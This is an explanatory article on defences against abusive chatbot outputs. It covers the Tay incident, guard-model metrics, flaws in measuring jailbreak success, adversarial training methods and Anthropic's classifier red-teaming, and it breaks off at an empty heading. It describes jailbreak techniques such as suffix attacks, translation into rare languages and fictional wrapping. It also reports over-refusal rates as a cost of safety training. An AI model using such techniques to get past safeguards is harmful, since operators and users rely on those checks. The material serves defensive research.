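# Defences against abusive chatbot outputs: adversarial training, access control and out-of-bounds answer detection

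## What abusive chatbot outputs are and how defences are measured

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An abusive output is a chatbot answer that insults, threatens or demeans someone, or helps someone do serious harm. Companies that run chatbots have three main ways to prevent such answers. They can train the model to resist attacks, check each answer and block those that fall out of bounds, or limit what the chatbot may answer depending on who is asking.

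The best-known early failure is Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours, according to O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a post on the forum 4chan urged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users also found a "repeat after me" feature that made the bot echo whatever they typed, and because Tay learned from its conversations, it later repeated some of the language unprompted. Tay's tweets denied the Holocaust and, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* reports that Tay was online for 16 hours, and MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) counts more than 96,000 tweets in that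 time. The MIT Technology Review writer got an obscene reply after doing little more than tease the bot.

Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the team had planned for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", a phrase that BBC's *Tay* quotes. But Ingram noted that the company apparently had no automatic filter for racist labels or common expletives. Ingram also reported that Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, thought a list of banned words, a narrower range of replies or a few days of human moderation would have helped.

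### Two senses of abuse

Microsoft blamed its chatbot Tay's offensive tweets on a "co-ordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted in South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s AI Twitter bot gets yanked offline after spouting racist, sexist tweets*. Abuse here means misuse of the chatbot, but the tweets were also abusive in the sense that they insulted people. These two kinds of abuse often occur separately. A chatbot can insult a user who did nothing to provoke it, or courteously give a fraudster an answer that leads to harm for someone who never sees the conversation.

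Operators use the same defences against abusive language and dangerous instructions because both do harm through the chatbot's answer. A jailbreak is an input written to make a chatbot give an answer that its makers trained or set it up to refuse. It can be used to get a slur or dangerous instructions, and in either case the operator has to stop the answer from reaching the user. Guard models, which are separate classifiers that label a message or an exchange as safe or unsafe, therefore tend to cover many harms at once. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), for instance, reports results for 14 categories of harm.

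Whether a chatbot's reply is abusive can depend on the message it answers. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls the production of harmful content the "Tay effect" and also describes a "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot goes along with something hateful that the user wrote. For example, "I agree with you!" looks harmless on its own but not as a reply to a hateful message. Checking only the reply will miss this, which is a good reason to check the whole exchange.

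### Where each defence acts

Suppose someone asks a pharmacy's chatbot which doses of a sedative are dangerous. Pharmacists and most other people have an ordinary reason to ask, but a few people do not.

The operator can first act on a message by checking who sent it. Access control ties what a chatbot may answer to the user's verified identity or role, so a logged-in pharmacist might get the full table and an anonymous visitor only a warning and a telephone number. Next, a guard model can read the message before the chatbot does. The chatbot then composes an answer that depends on its weights, the numbers that training has set. Adversarial training changed those weights weeks or months earlier, by training the model on attacks made against it so that it answers them safely.

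While the chatbot generates an answer, a small classifier called a probe can check the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word, instead of the text. Once the answer is complete, a guard model can judge it together with the question, or an anomaly detector can score how much it differs from the detector's training data, without assessing whether it is harmful. If the answer fails a check, the user gets a stock reply instead. Dinan and colleagues describe a two-stage system of this kind from 2020, in which a classifier checks the chatbot's output and a canned response replaces anything it flags.

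What a check should catch depends on what the operator means by "out of bounds", and the phrase has three meanings:

- The content is forbidden whoever asks and wherever. Tay's denial of the Holocaust is an example.
- The answer is off the chatbot's subject. If an airline's booking assistant starts giving tax advice, nobody need be insulted or endangered, but the airline never meant to offer it.
- The answer is not meant for this user. Dinan and colleagues cite a chatbot that read out a newspaper article announcing that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which is fine for an adult and wrong for a small child.

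A detector that works well on one of these can be useless on another. The tax advice may be correct and polite, so a guard model that checks for harm would find nothing to block. No text classifier could identify the Santa Claus answer as a problem unless it was also given the reader's age.

### The four measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain an abusive output. It applies to any defence because it depends only on the final output. Detectors are also measured by recall, the share of abusive exchanges they flag, and by the false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges they flag. Even without a detector, a chatbot can over-refuse, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

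A test prompt in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows the difference between over-refusal and a false positive. The prompt asks for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay. Google's Gemma-3-12B refused and called the murdering concerning, which is over-refusal. Meta's Llama-3-8B answered, but a monitor reading its internal activations flagged the request anyway, which is a false positive.

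Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall by catching more abuse, but it also raises the false positive rate by flagging more innocent traffic, so neither figure is very informative alone. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, found that four dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models did, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items.

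The fairer comparison holds one measure fixed and compares models on the other. *Iris Content Guard* set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, its own classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. Another model, GLM, had the second-best F1 score on responses, which averages precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful items caught). Its F1 score gave no indication that it would catch only 48.3% of harmful responses under the 5% limit.

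All of these measures also assume that the test items are correctly labelled as harmful or harmless. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed its classifier's false positives and found that a notable portion were items labelled safe in the benchmark that a reasonable person might well have flagged.

### When abuse is rare

Most people who talk to a chatbot are not trying to abuse anything, and this makes a detector's flags much less trustworthy than its headline figures suggest. Take 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are abusive, and a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 abusive exchanges. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Of roughly 1,090 flags, 90 are right, or about 8%. In general,

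precision = (recall × abusive share) ÷ (recall × abusive share + false positive rate × harmless share).

Better recall hardly helps, because even if a detector caught all 100, only about 9% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one mistake in some 11,000 harmless exchanges. At the 5% false positive limit common in research, the same traffic would yield about 50,000 false flags, and fewer than one flag in 500 would be right even at 93% recall.

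Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this point to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on detecting intruders in computer networks, and complains that people still do not grasp how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. A prevalence of one in 10,000 is plausible for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those messages are not abusive, but detecting them poses the same problem, and OpenAI explained it with the same arithmetic, using a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

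*Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish, compared several guard models on 3,000 random prompts that people had sent to Polish chatbots. Annotators judged whether each model's flags were correct according to that model's own list of harms.

| Guard model | Prompts flagged | Flags that were right | Prompts flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 2.83% | 77.7% | 0.63% |
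| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 6.87% | 31.6% | 4.70% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 19.37% | 11.4% | 17.17% |

A few percent of these prompts were harmful, far more than one in 10,000, so rarer abuse would lower the figures in the middle column further. *Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish classifier, explains that a model can do badly here and well in published tests because test sets are enriched with harmful examples. One of the sets it used was 43.7% harmful and another was entirely harmful, and a detector that flags freely looks excellent on such sets.

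Results also depend on which harmless items a test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector, set to catch 80% of attacks, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. When attacks made up 2% of cases, 7.6% of its flags were correct. When they made up 0.1%, only 0.4% were.

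Whether 8% is bad depends on what a flag triggers. If it only blocks one answer, one harmless exchange in 1,000 is wrongly blocked and most users will never notice. If it closes an account or alerts the police, more than nine in ten of the people affected are innocent. The calculation also treats each exchange separately, so it doesn't account for abuse spread over many messages.

### Why attack success rates cannot be ranked across papers

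A chatbot's attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried, how many attempts they allowed and who or what judged the answers. The same chatbot can therefore have different rates in different tests.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks. Some only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Answering an allowed request raises the measured attack success rate even though the chatbot has done nothing wrong.

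The number of attempts matters because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed later. Many papers count a request as a success if any attempt at it works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance, and 392 attempts give 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival, but had used the best of 392 responses per request for their own attack and only one response per request for the rival.

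In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks on one small open model by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. Initially, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in fiction by 64% to 32%. After the change, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%.

The choice of judge may matter most. The same authors tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, and measured a success rate of 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another. The first judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second used a language model to rate whether the answer was specific and convincing. In a sample of 50 answers that the authors read from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

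Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that a punctuation mismatch had distorted their results. Their rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. The judge's list of refusals contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed at least 49 refusals that the newer model had written with curly ones. A judge that assessed the content of the responses gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%. Niloy and Rahaman call these rates provisional because they have not yet validated that judge against human labels.

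A judge with a respectable accuracy can still mislead. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(judge's recall × α) + (judge's false positive rate × (1 − α)),

and both error rates can differ from one chatbot to the next, because chatbots write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates come out at 46% and 60%.

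A defence with a 5% attack success rate in one paper may be weaker than a defence with a 20% rate in another. A useful comparison requires one team to run the same attacks with and without the defence, allow the same number of attempts each time, and check its judge's verdicts by hand on both sets of answers.

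## The case for training the chatbot against attacks

Adversarial training puts the defence into the chatbot's weights. If it makes abusive answers unlikely enough, whatever the user writes, the operator has little to filter. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) gave practical reasons to prefer this to a separate guard model. A second model needs extra computing power and makes the system harder to share, and people who download the chatbot can leave the guard model out. Trained-in safety comes with the weights, though someone with enough skill can retrain them.

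A jailbroken chatbot can also help its user disguise an answer so that an output filter misses it, a weakness that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) describe in *HarmBench*, citing earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues. A chatbot that refuses from the start doesn't give this help. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that operators should combine filters with defences inside the model.

Supporters also like that every attack someone finds becomes training data. When people turned Tay abusive, Microsoft took it offline. A developer who uses adversarial training can instead train the next version on each successful attack, paired with the answer the chatbot should have given. Supporters hope the new version will also resist similar attacks, and studies such as *CHASE* (2026) test for this directly.

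### A game between attacker and trainer

Researchers describe adversarial training as a game between two players. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the trainer's goal in a form they take from Madry and colleagues:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a request, y for the right answer to it, δ for a change that the attacker makes to the request, and T(x) for the set of changes the attacker may make. The loss L grows as the chatbot's output, f_θ(x + δ), gets further from the right answer. The attacker picks the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. They repeat this for thousands of steps.

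A toy example shows what the resulting guarantee covers. Suppose a chatbot scores each request by how harmful it appears and refuses anything above a threshold. Harmful requests score 10 and harmless ones score 4. The attacker may reword a harmful request to lower its score by up to 3, so the lowest score it can reach is 7. A threshold of 6 then stops every allowed attack and still lets the chatbot answer every harmless request. The loss is zero, so training has nothing left to improve.

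If an attacker can now lower the score by 5, the harmful request scores 5, which is below the threshold of 6, and the chatbot answers it. A threshold of 4.5 would have stopped this attack, but both thresholds give zero loss in training, so the objective doesn't favour 4.5 over 6. Allowing every conceivable attack in training wouldn't solve the problem either. If attackers may lower the score by 7, harmful requests score 3, which is below the harmless ones, and any threshold that stops them also stops ordinary users. Allowing a wider set of attacks can therefore improve protection but increase over-refusal.

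Training does not guarantee protection even against attacks in the allowed set. The formula averages only over requests in the training data, so the chatbot may still fail on other requests. The trainer also has to search for the worst attack and may not find it.

Adversarial training has to be adapted for language models because an attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, whereas someone attacking a chatbot usually wants a particular harmful answer. Developers therefore often train a language model against the input change that makes one chosen harmful answer most likely.

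### People as the attackers

In the early experiments on dialogue, crowdworkers played the attacker. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained a classifier to label messages as offensive or safe, using about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would label safe. They could score up to five points per session, with two tries at each point. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the exercise, for three rounds in all. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

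The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. When Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write something offensive with no classifier to beat, 18.2% of the messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Workers instead used negation, figures of speech and remarks that offend only people who know some background fact, all of which a list of banned words would miss.

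To separate the effect of the attacks from that of the extra data, the researchers trained another classifier on 3,000 of the freely written messages. In each set, they included nine safe messages for every offensive one. The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages, in percent.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Freely written messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
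| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Plus freely written messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Plus messages written to fool a classifier | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero because only messages that had fooled it could enter that test. Each retrained classifier also had an advantage on the kind of message it had trained on. Even so, the gap between 41.8 and 67.6 is large for the same amount of data, and it supports the claim that a classifier learns something from attacks that it doesn't learn from ordinary examples of abuse.

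The classifier trained on attacks was more robust, but it raised more false alarms on ordinary text. On the Wikipedia comments, it caught slightly more abuse than the original (86.1% against 81.5%), but only 71.4% of its flags were correct, compared with 85.3% for the original.

The study also includes real attacks from outside the allowed set. After the third round, the researchers showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with something offensive. The classifier had trained only on single messages, so its training had not covered replies that are insulting only in context. The workers' average score rose back to 2.89, even though this classifier was the most hardened yet. Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 of these replies and trained on them as well. The best classifier that could read the conversation reached an F1 of 66.4 on new examples, compared with 59.0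 for the same design without the conversation.

### Trained-in safety against a filter

This work hardened a classifier, but a chatbot has to write its own answers. Xu and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research like most of the 2019 team, extended the approach to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion weights. They asked crowdworkers to try to get several bots to say something offensive. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 78,874 messages from 5,784 conversations. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

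The researchers then compared two ways of using one guard model. In the first, it ran as a filter during conversations. If it flagged the user's message or the bot's reply, the bot changed the subject to a random harmless topic. In the second, the guard model ran only once, over BlenderBot's training conversations. Wherever it flagged something, the researchers replaced the original reply with a change of subject, and they retrained BlenderBot on the result. The retrained chatbot then had to recognise when to change the subject without the guard model.

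Xu and colleagues did not rely on deleting the offensive conversations, though that would have been simpler, because a chatbot trained without hostile messages does not learn how to respond to them. Their models also often copied the user's wording.

Each version of BlenderBot replied in 180 hostile conversations kept out of training, and three people judged each reply. In a separate test, people compared ordinary conversations and said which bot they would rather talk to at length.

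| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies under attack | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | – |
| Safety trained in | 75.6% | 46% |
| Same guard model as a filter | 87.2% | 45% |
| Guard model trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | 47% |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |

When both methods used the same guard model, filtering cut unsafe replies from 45% to 12.8%, while training cut them to 24.4%. In a test of 180 conversations, that means 157 safe replies with filtering and 136 with training. The figures are directly comparable because one team ran the same attacks on the same chatbot and used human judges throughout.

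Neither method reduced engagement much. The preferences of 45%, 46% and 47% are too close to an even split to count as a real loss. But people clearly preferred the original to a bot with the topic filter, which avoided subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice. They also preferred the original, by 60% to 40%, to a version trained to give a bland apology instead of proposing a new topic. So users seem to care about how a chatbot declines as well as how often.

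The trained-in version could still be evasive. When it continued threads from Reddit, a forum site where people often use offensive language, it changed the subject 66.1% of the time. An automatic classifier flagged 0.9% of its replies there, against 10.0% for the original. The researchers could make it less evasive, but not without more of its replies being flagged. With less weight on the safety examples in training, it changed the subject in 12.6% of cases, and the classifier flagged 5.6% of its replies.

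Xu and colleagues trained safety into BlenderBot using ordinary conversations and used the hostile ones only to test it, so the result does not show that adversarial training fails. They did train the guard model on attacks, which raised its F1 score on hostile conversations from about 61 to 80.8. A version that read only single messages still reached 78.3, so most of the gain came from the attacks rather than the added context. The experiment therefore supports the claim that attacks make good training data, which is half of the supporters' case. It did not test training a chatbot's own answers on attacks, and Xu and colleagues named better trained-in safety as an important next step.

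### Training large models on written attacks

Mazeika and colleagues took that step with a method called R2D2. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) gives the full name as Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. They presented R2D2 with HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests and tasks, and used the benchmark to compare 18 kinds of attack and 33 models and defences.

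R2D2 is dynamic because it keeps searching for new attacks while the model trains. It uses suffix attacks, in which a program searches for text that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to the end of a request. In an earlier experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model on a fixed list of harmful prompts, so the attacks did not adapt as the model's weights changed.

Xhonneux and colleagues write R2D2's loss roughly like this, where p is the probability that the model gives an answer:

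loss = − log p(refusal, given the attacked request) + log p(harmful answer, given the attacked request) − log p(good answer, given an ordinary request)

Training lowers the loss, which makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The last term rewards good answers to ordinary requests. Mazeika and colleagues found they needed this term because without it a model can do very well by refusing everything.

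R2D2 gave better protection against suffix attacks than any earlier defence, but it takes a lot of computation. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program can't change one token gradually into another, so it has to search for attacks by trying combinations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Efficient searches test only a tiny fraction of these, but a single attack can still take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. R2D2 saves time by updating its attacks only at intervals during training, so the model spends much of its training on slightly outdated attacks.

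The protection also came with over-refusal that earlier tests had missed. In a chat model's input, markers around each message show who is speaking. Testers had included these markers when measuring safety but left them out when measuring usefulness, although real chatbots always use them. Xhonneux and colleagues put the markers back and asked 40 harmless questions with the same grammar as HarmBench's harmful ones, such as a request to tell a story. The R2D2 model often refused, and the researchers concluded that it had partly learned to react to the phrasing of the harmful requests.

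### Attacks that nobody could type

A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues alter these embeddings instead of searching for words. Because embeddings, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts, calculus gives the direction of change that most increases the probability of the harmful answer. The attacker takes ten small steps in that direction and must keep each embedding within a fixed distance of the original, between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size. Training then proceeds much as in R2D2.

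This is why one attack takes about 128 times less computing than one of R2D2's, and the whole training run takes 299 times less. Xhonneux and colleagues call the method continuous adversarial training. They also tried a variant that needs no ordinary conversations, because its loss penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour.

No text corresponds to the altered embeddings, so no user could send such an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training against it also helps with attacks that people can send, using five open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Both versions resisted written attacks much better than the untrained models did. These attacks included suffixes and jailbreaks that another language model had composed. Both versions also refused far fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model. Each robustness test used only 40 harmful requests, because running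 the written attacks took so much computation.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why this works. They analysed a much simplified language model whose task is to predict a number from N examples in its prompt. If an attacker may alter M of the examples by up to ρ each, they proved that the model's error is at most of the order of

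(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (the sum of σ⁴) ÷ (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. Here ε is how far the embeddings could move during training, and the σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. The limit falls as ε grows, so practice against altered embeddings limits the harm from altered inputs. That is a real theorem about a toy. The model predicts numbers instead of writing sentences, and a limit on the error can fall without the error itself falling.

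The limit in the formula is lower when no singular value is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty for uneven singular values. They call the result embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training, and tested it with six attacks on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the average success rate of the six attacks. It also shows usefulness, measured as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length.

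| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous | Regularised | Usefulness: original | Continuous | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
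| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Both methods make the attacks fail far more often, which is strong evidence that training on altered embeddings also protects against written attacks. The evidence for the penalty is weaker. Fu and Wang say that it gives a better balance of safety and usefulness, and this is true for four of the models. On Vicuna and Mistral, usefulness nearly doubles for a small loss of robustness, while on Llama-2 and Qwen, robustness improves for a small loss of usefulness. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma, the penalty makes both worse.

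The right half of the table should worry supporters more, because usefulness fell in all twelve cases. Mistral went from winning 91% of comparisons to winning 16%, and few companies would release a chatbot after a fall like that, however well it resisted attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that their models stayed useful, but they tested this largely with multiple-choice exams, which may not reveal that a model's open-ended answers have got worse. The two teams also used different training settings, so Fu and Wang's choices may explain part of the loss.

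### Attacks on the inner layers

An attacker in training can also alter the activations deeper in the network instead of the input, which is called latent adversarial training. Like the embedding method, it takes little compute because activations are numbers, so calculus can replace the search for words. An advantage specific to this method, according to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), is that the middle layers of a network represent abstract features of a text rather than its exact wording, so a change there can cause a failure without anyone having to find the words that would trigger it.

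Developers can only collect attacks that somebody has thought of. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) addresses failures for which the trainer has no examples, and reports gains on image recognition, language understanding and text generation. It also warns that robustness techniques sometimes made models weaker against new kinds of failure.

Later versions of the method gave the attacker a specific harmful answer to aim for. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that this makes the training too narrow. Real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of harmful answer, such as fiction, computer code or a reply in another language, and a model trained against one kind may remain vulnerable to the rest. In their view, the attacker therefore needs more variety as well as more strength.

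Their attacker therefore has no target answer. It measures how each of 64 changes to an early layer shifts the activations ten layers later, averaged over several harmful requests, and adjusts the changes to maximise the nuclear norm of these shifts. The nuclear norm is high when the shifts are large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.41 if they point the same way. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all 64 changes, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

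Finding 64 attacks together takes 0.012 seconds per attack, compared with 0.85 seconds for the targeted method, but needs about 64 times as much memory for activations. The table compares the two methods. Harmfulness is a score out of 100 for how far the model complied with harmful requests, averaged over seven kinds of attack. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model refused, and general ability is average accuracy on three standard tests.

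| Model | Training | Harmfulness under attack | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| | Targeted | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | Targeted | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
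| | Targeted | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| | Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

These results are the strongest evidence for adversarial training. Harmfulness fell by 73% to 90%, while general ability dropped by less than three points. In direct comparisons with the original models' answers, the trained models' answers won 47.6% to 48.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. These losses are much smaller than the one Fu and Wang measured. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues kept the answers to harmless requests so close to the original model's, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

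The main weakness is over-refusal, which roughly doubled on Qwen and Llama and more than tripled on Mistral. The test uses deliberately borderline requests, so ordinary users would encounter far fewer refusals than the table suggests. However, Chen and colleagues also trained the models on 1,000 borderline requests from the same collection. The training and test requests were separate but very similar, so over-refusal could well be higher on borderline requests from elsewhere.

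A further experiment on Qwen tested the central claim of adversarial training, that the attacks themselves make the model robust. Chen and colleagues trained one version to refuse harmful requests without an attacker. It learned its training examples faster and more accurately than any other version but was the most vulnerable to attack. Training against a single targeted change helped somewhat, and training against 64 very different changes helped most. Using 512 changes was no better. So training a model on many refusals isn't enough, and beyond some point more attacks help only if they are of new kinds.

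All the large-model results here come from open models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness among the models they tested, which is some reason, though not proof, to expect similar results in larger models.

### Can users teach a chatbot abuse?

What happened to Tay seems like a reason not to train a chatbot on anything hostile people write. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) used two small chatbots and simulated users to show that hostile users can teach abuse to a chatbot that trains on its recent conversations. Filters prevented most of this, but they were less effective when the attackers adapted to them. A small version of BlenderBot, whose makers had tuned it on carefully chosen conversations, resisted the attacks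 better than the other chatbot when users sent it harmless messages.

The chatbots in these cases go wrong because they learn to imitate their users. Training treats users' messages as examples of how to reply, so the chatbots learn to repeat users' insults. Adversarial training uses the same messages as prompts, and the developer supplies the replies. More abuse then gives the chatbot more training in declining it. The objection is strong against letting a chatbot learn from raw conversations, but it mostly doesn't apply to adversarial training.

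Collecting attacks from live traffic still carries some risk, because the developer has to filter the attacks from ordinary messages, and people who can fool the filter can slip bad examples into the training data. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by hiring people to attack their bots and having three others check the labels. This gives cleaner data, but far less than the users of a popular chatbot would supply.

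## The case for classifiers that check every exchange

Training a chatbot against attacks changes the weights it uses for everything else, which is how some of Fu and Wang's models became both harder to attack and much less useful. A guard model is a separate network, so training it can't make the chatbot worse at chemistry or French. It only has to learn to tell whether an exchange breaks the operator's rules. If someone finds a way past it, the operator can retrain it in days or weeks without changing the chatbot.

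The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that, before trying classifiers, they fine-tuned a chatbot on attacks that had worked. The resulting resistance did not carry over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

### Learning from written rules

A guard model needs many examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, but few real conversations involve someone seeking help with a chemical weapon. Sharma and colleagues therefore generate their examples from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. For chemical weapons, the harmless topics include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the harmful ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

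A language model without safety training writes questions for every item on both sides, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by using software to translate the existing ones, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known attack techniques and ask it to invent new attacks. They then add a large pool of harmless material from contractors.

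The harmless rules are meant to limit over-refusal. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block any mention of a toxin. Examples that are only just permitted teach it to distinguish allowed content from forbidden content.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's message. The other read only the chatbot's answer and scored it again after every token, because chatbots display answers as they write them and an operator can't take back what the user has already read. This classifier had to predict from the text so far whether the full answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold.

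### From 86% to 4.4%

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by red-teaming it, or having people attack it to find its weaknesses. They offered up to $15,000 for a way to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got all ten questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

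The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons only, which used less compute and was less restrictive. They tested it on computer-generated attacks, including techniques they had left out of the classifiers' training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of attacks succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The researchers had discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% is not typical of jailbreaks in general. The comparison is still fair because both systems faced the same attacks.

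The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they led Claude to refuse about 19 more, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals of harmless chemistry questions.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of Claude guarded by classifiers. For the first five days, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, feedback that a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have retrained them after the first success.

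### Reading the question and the answer together

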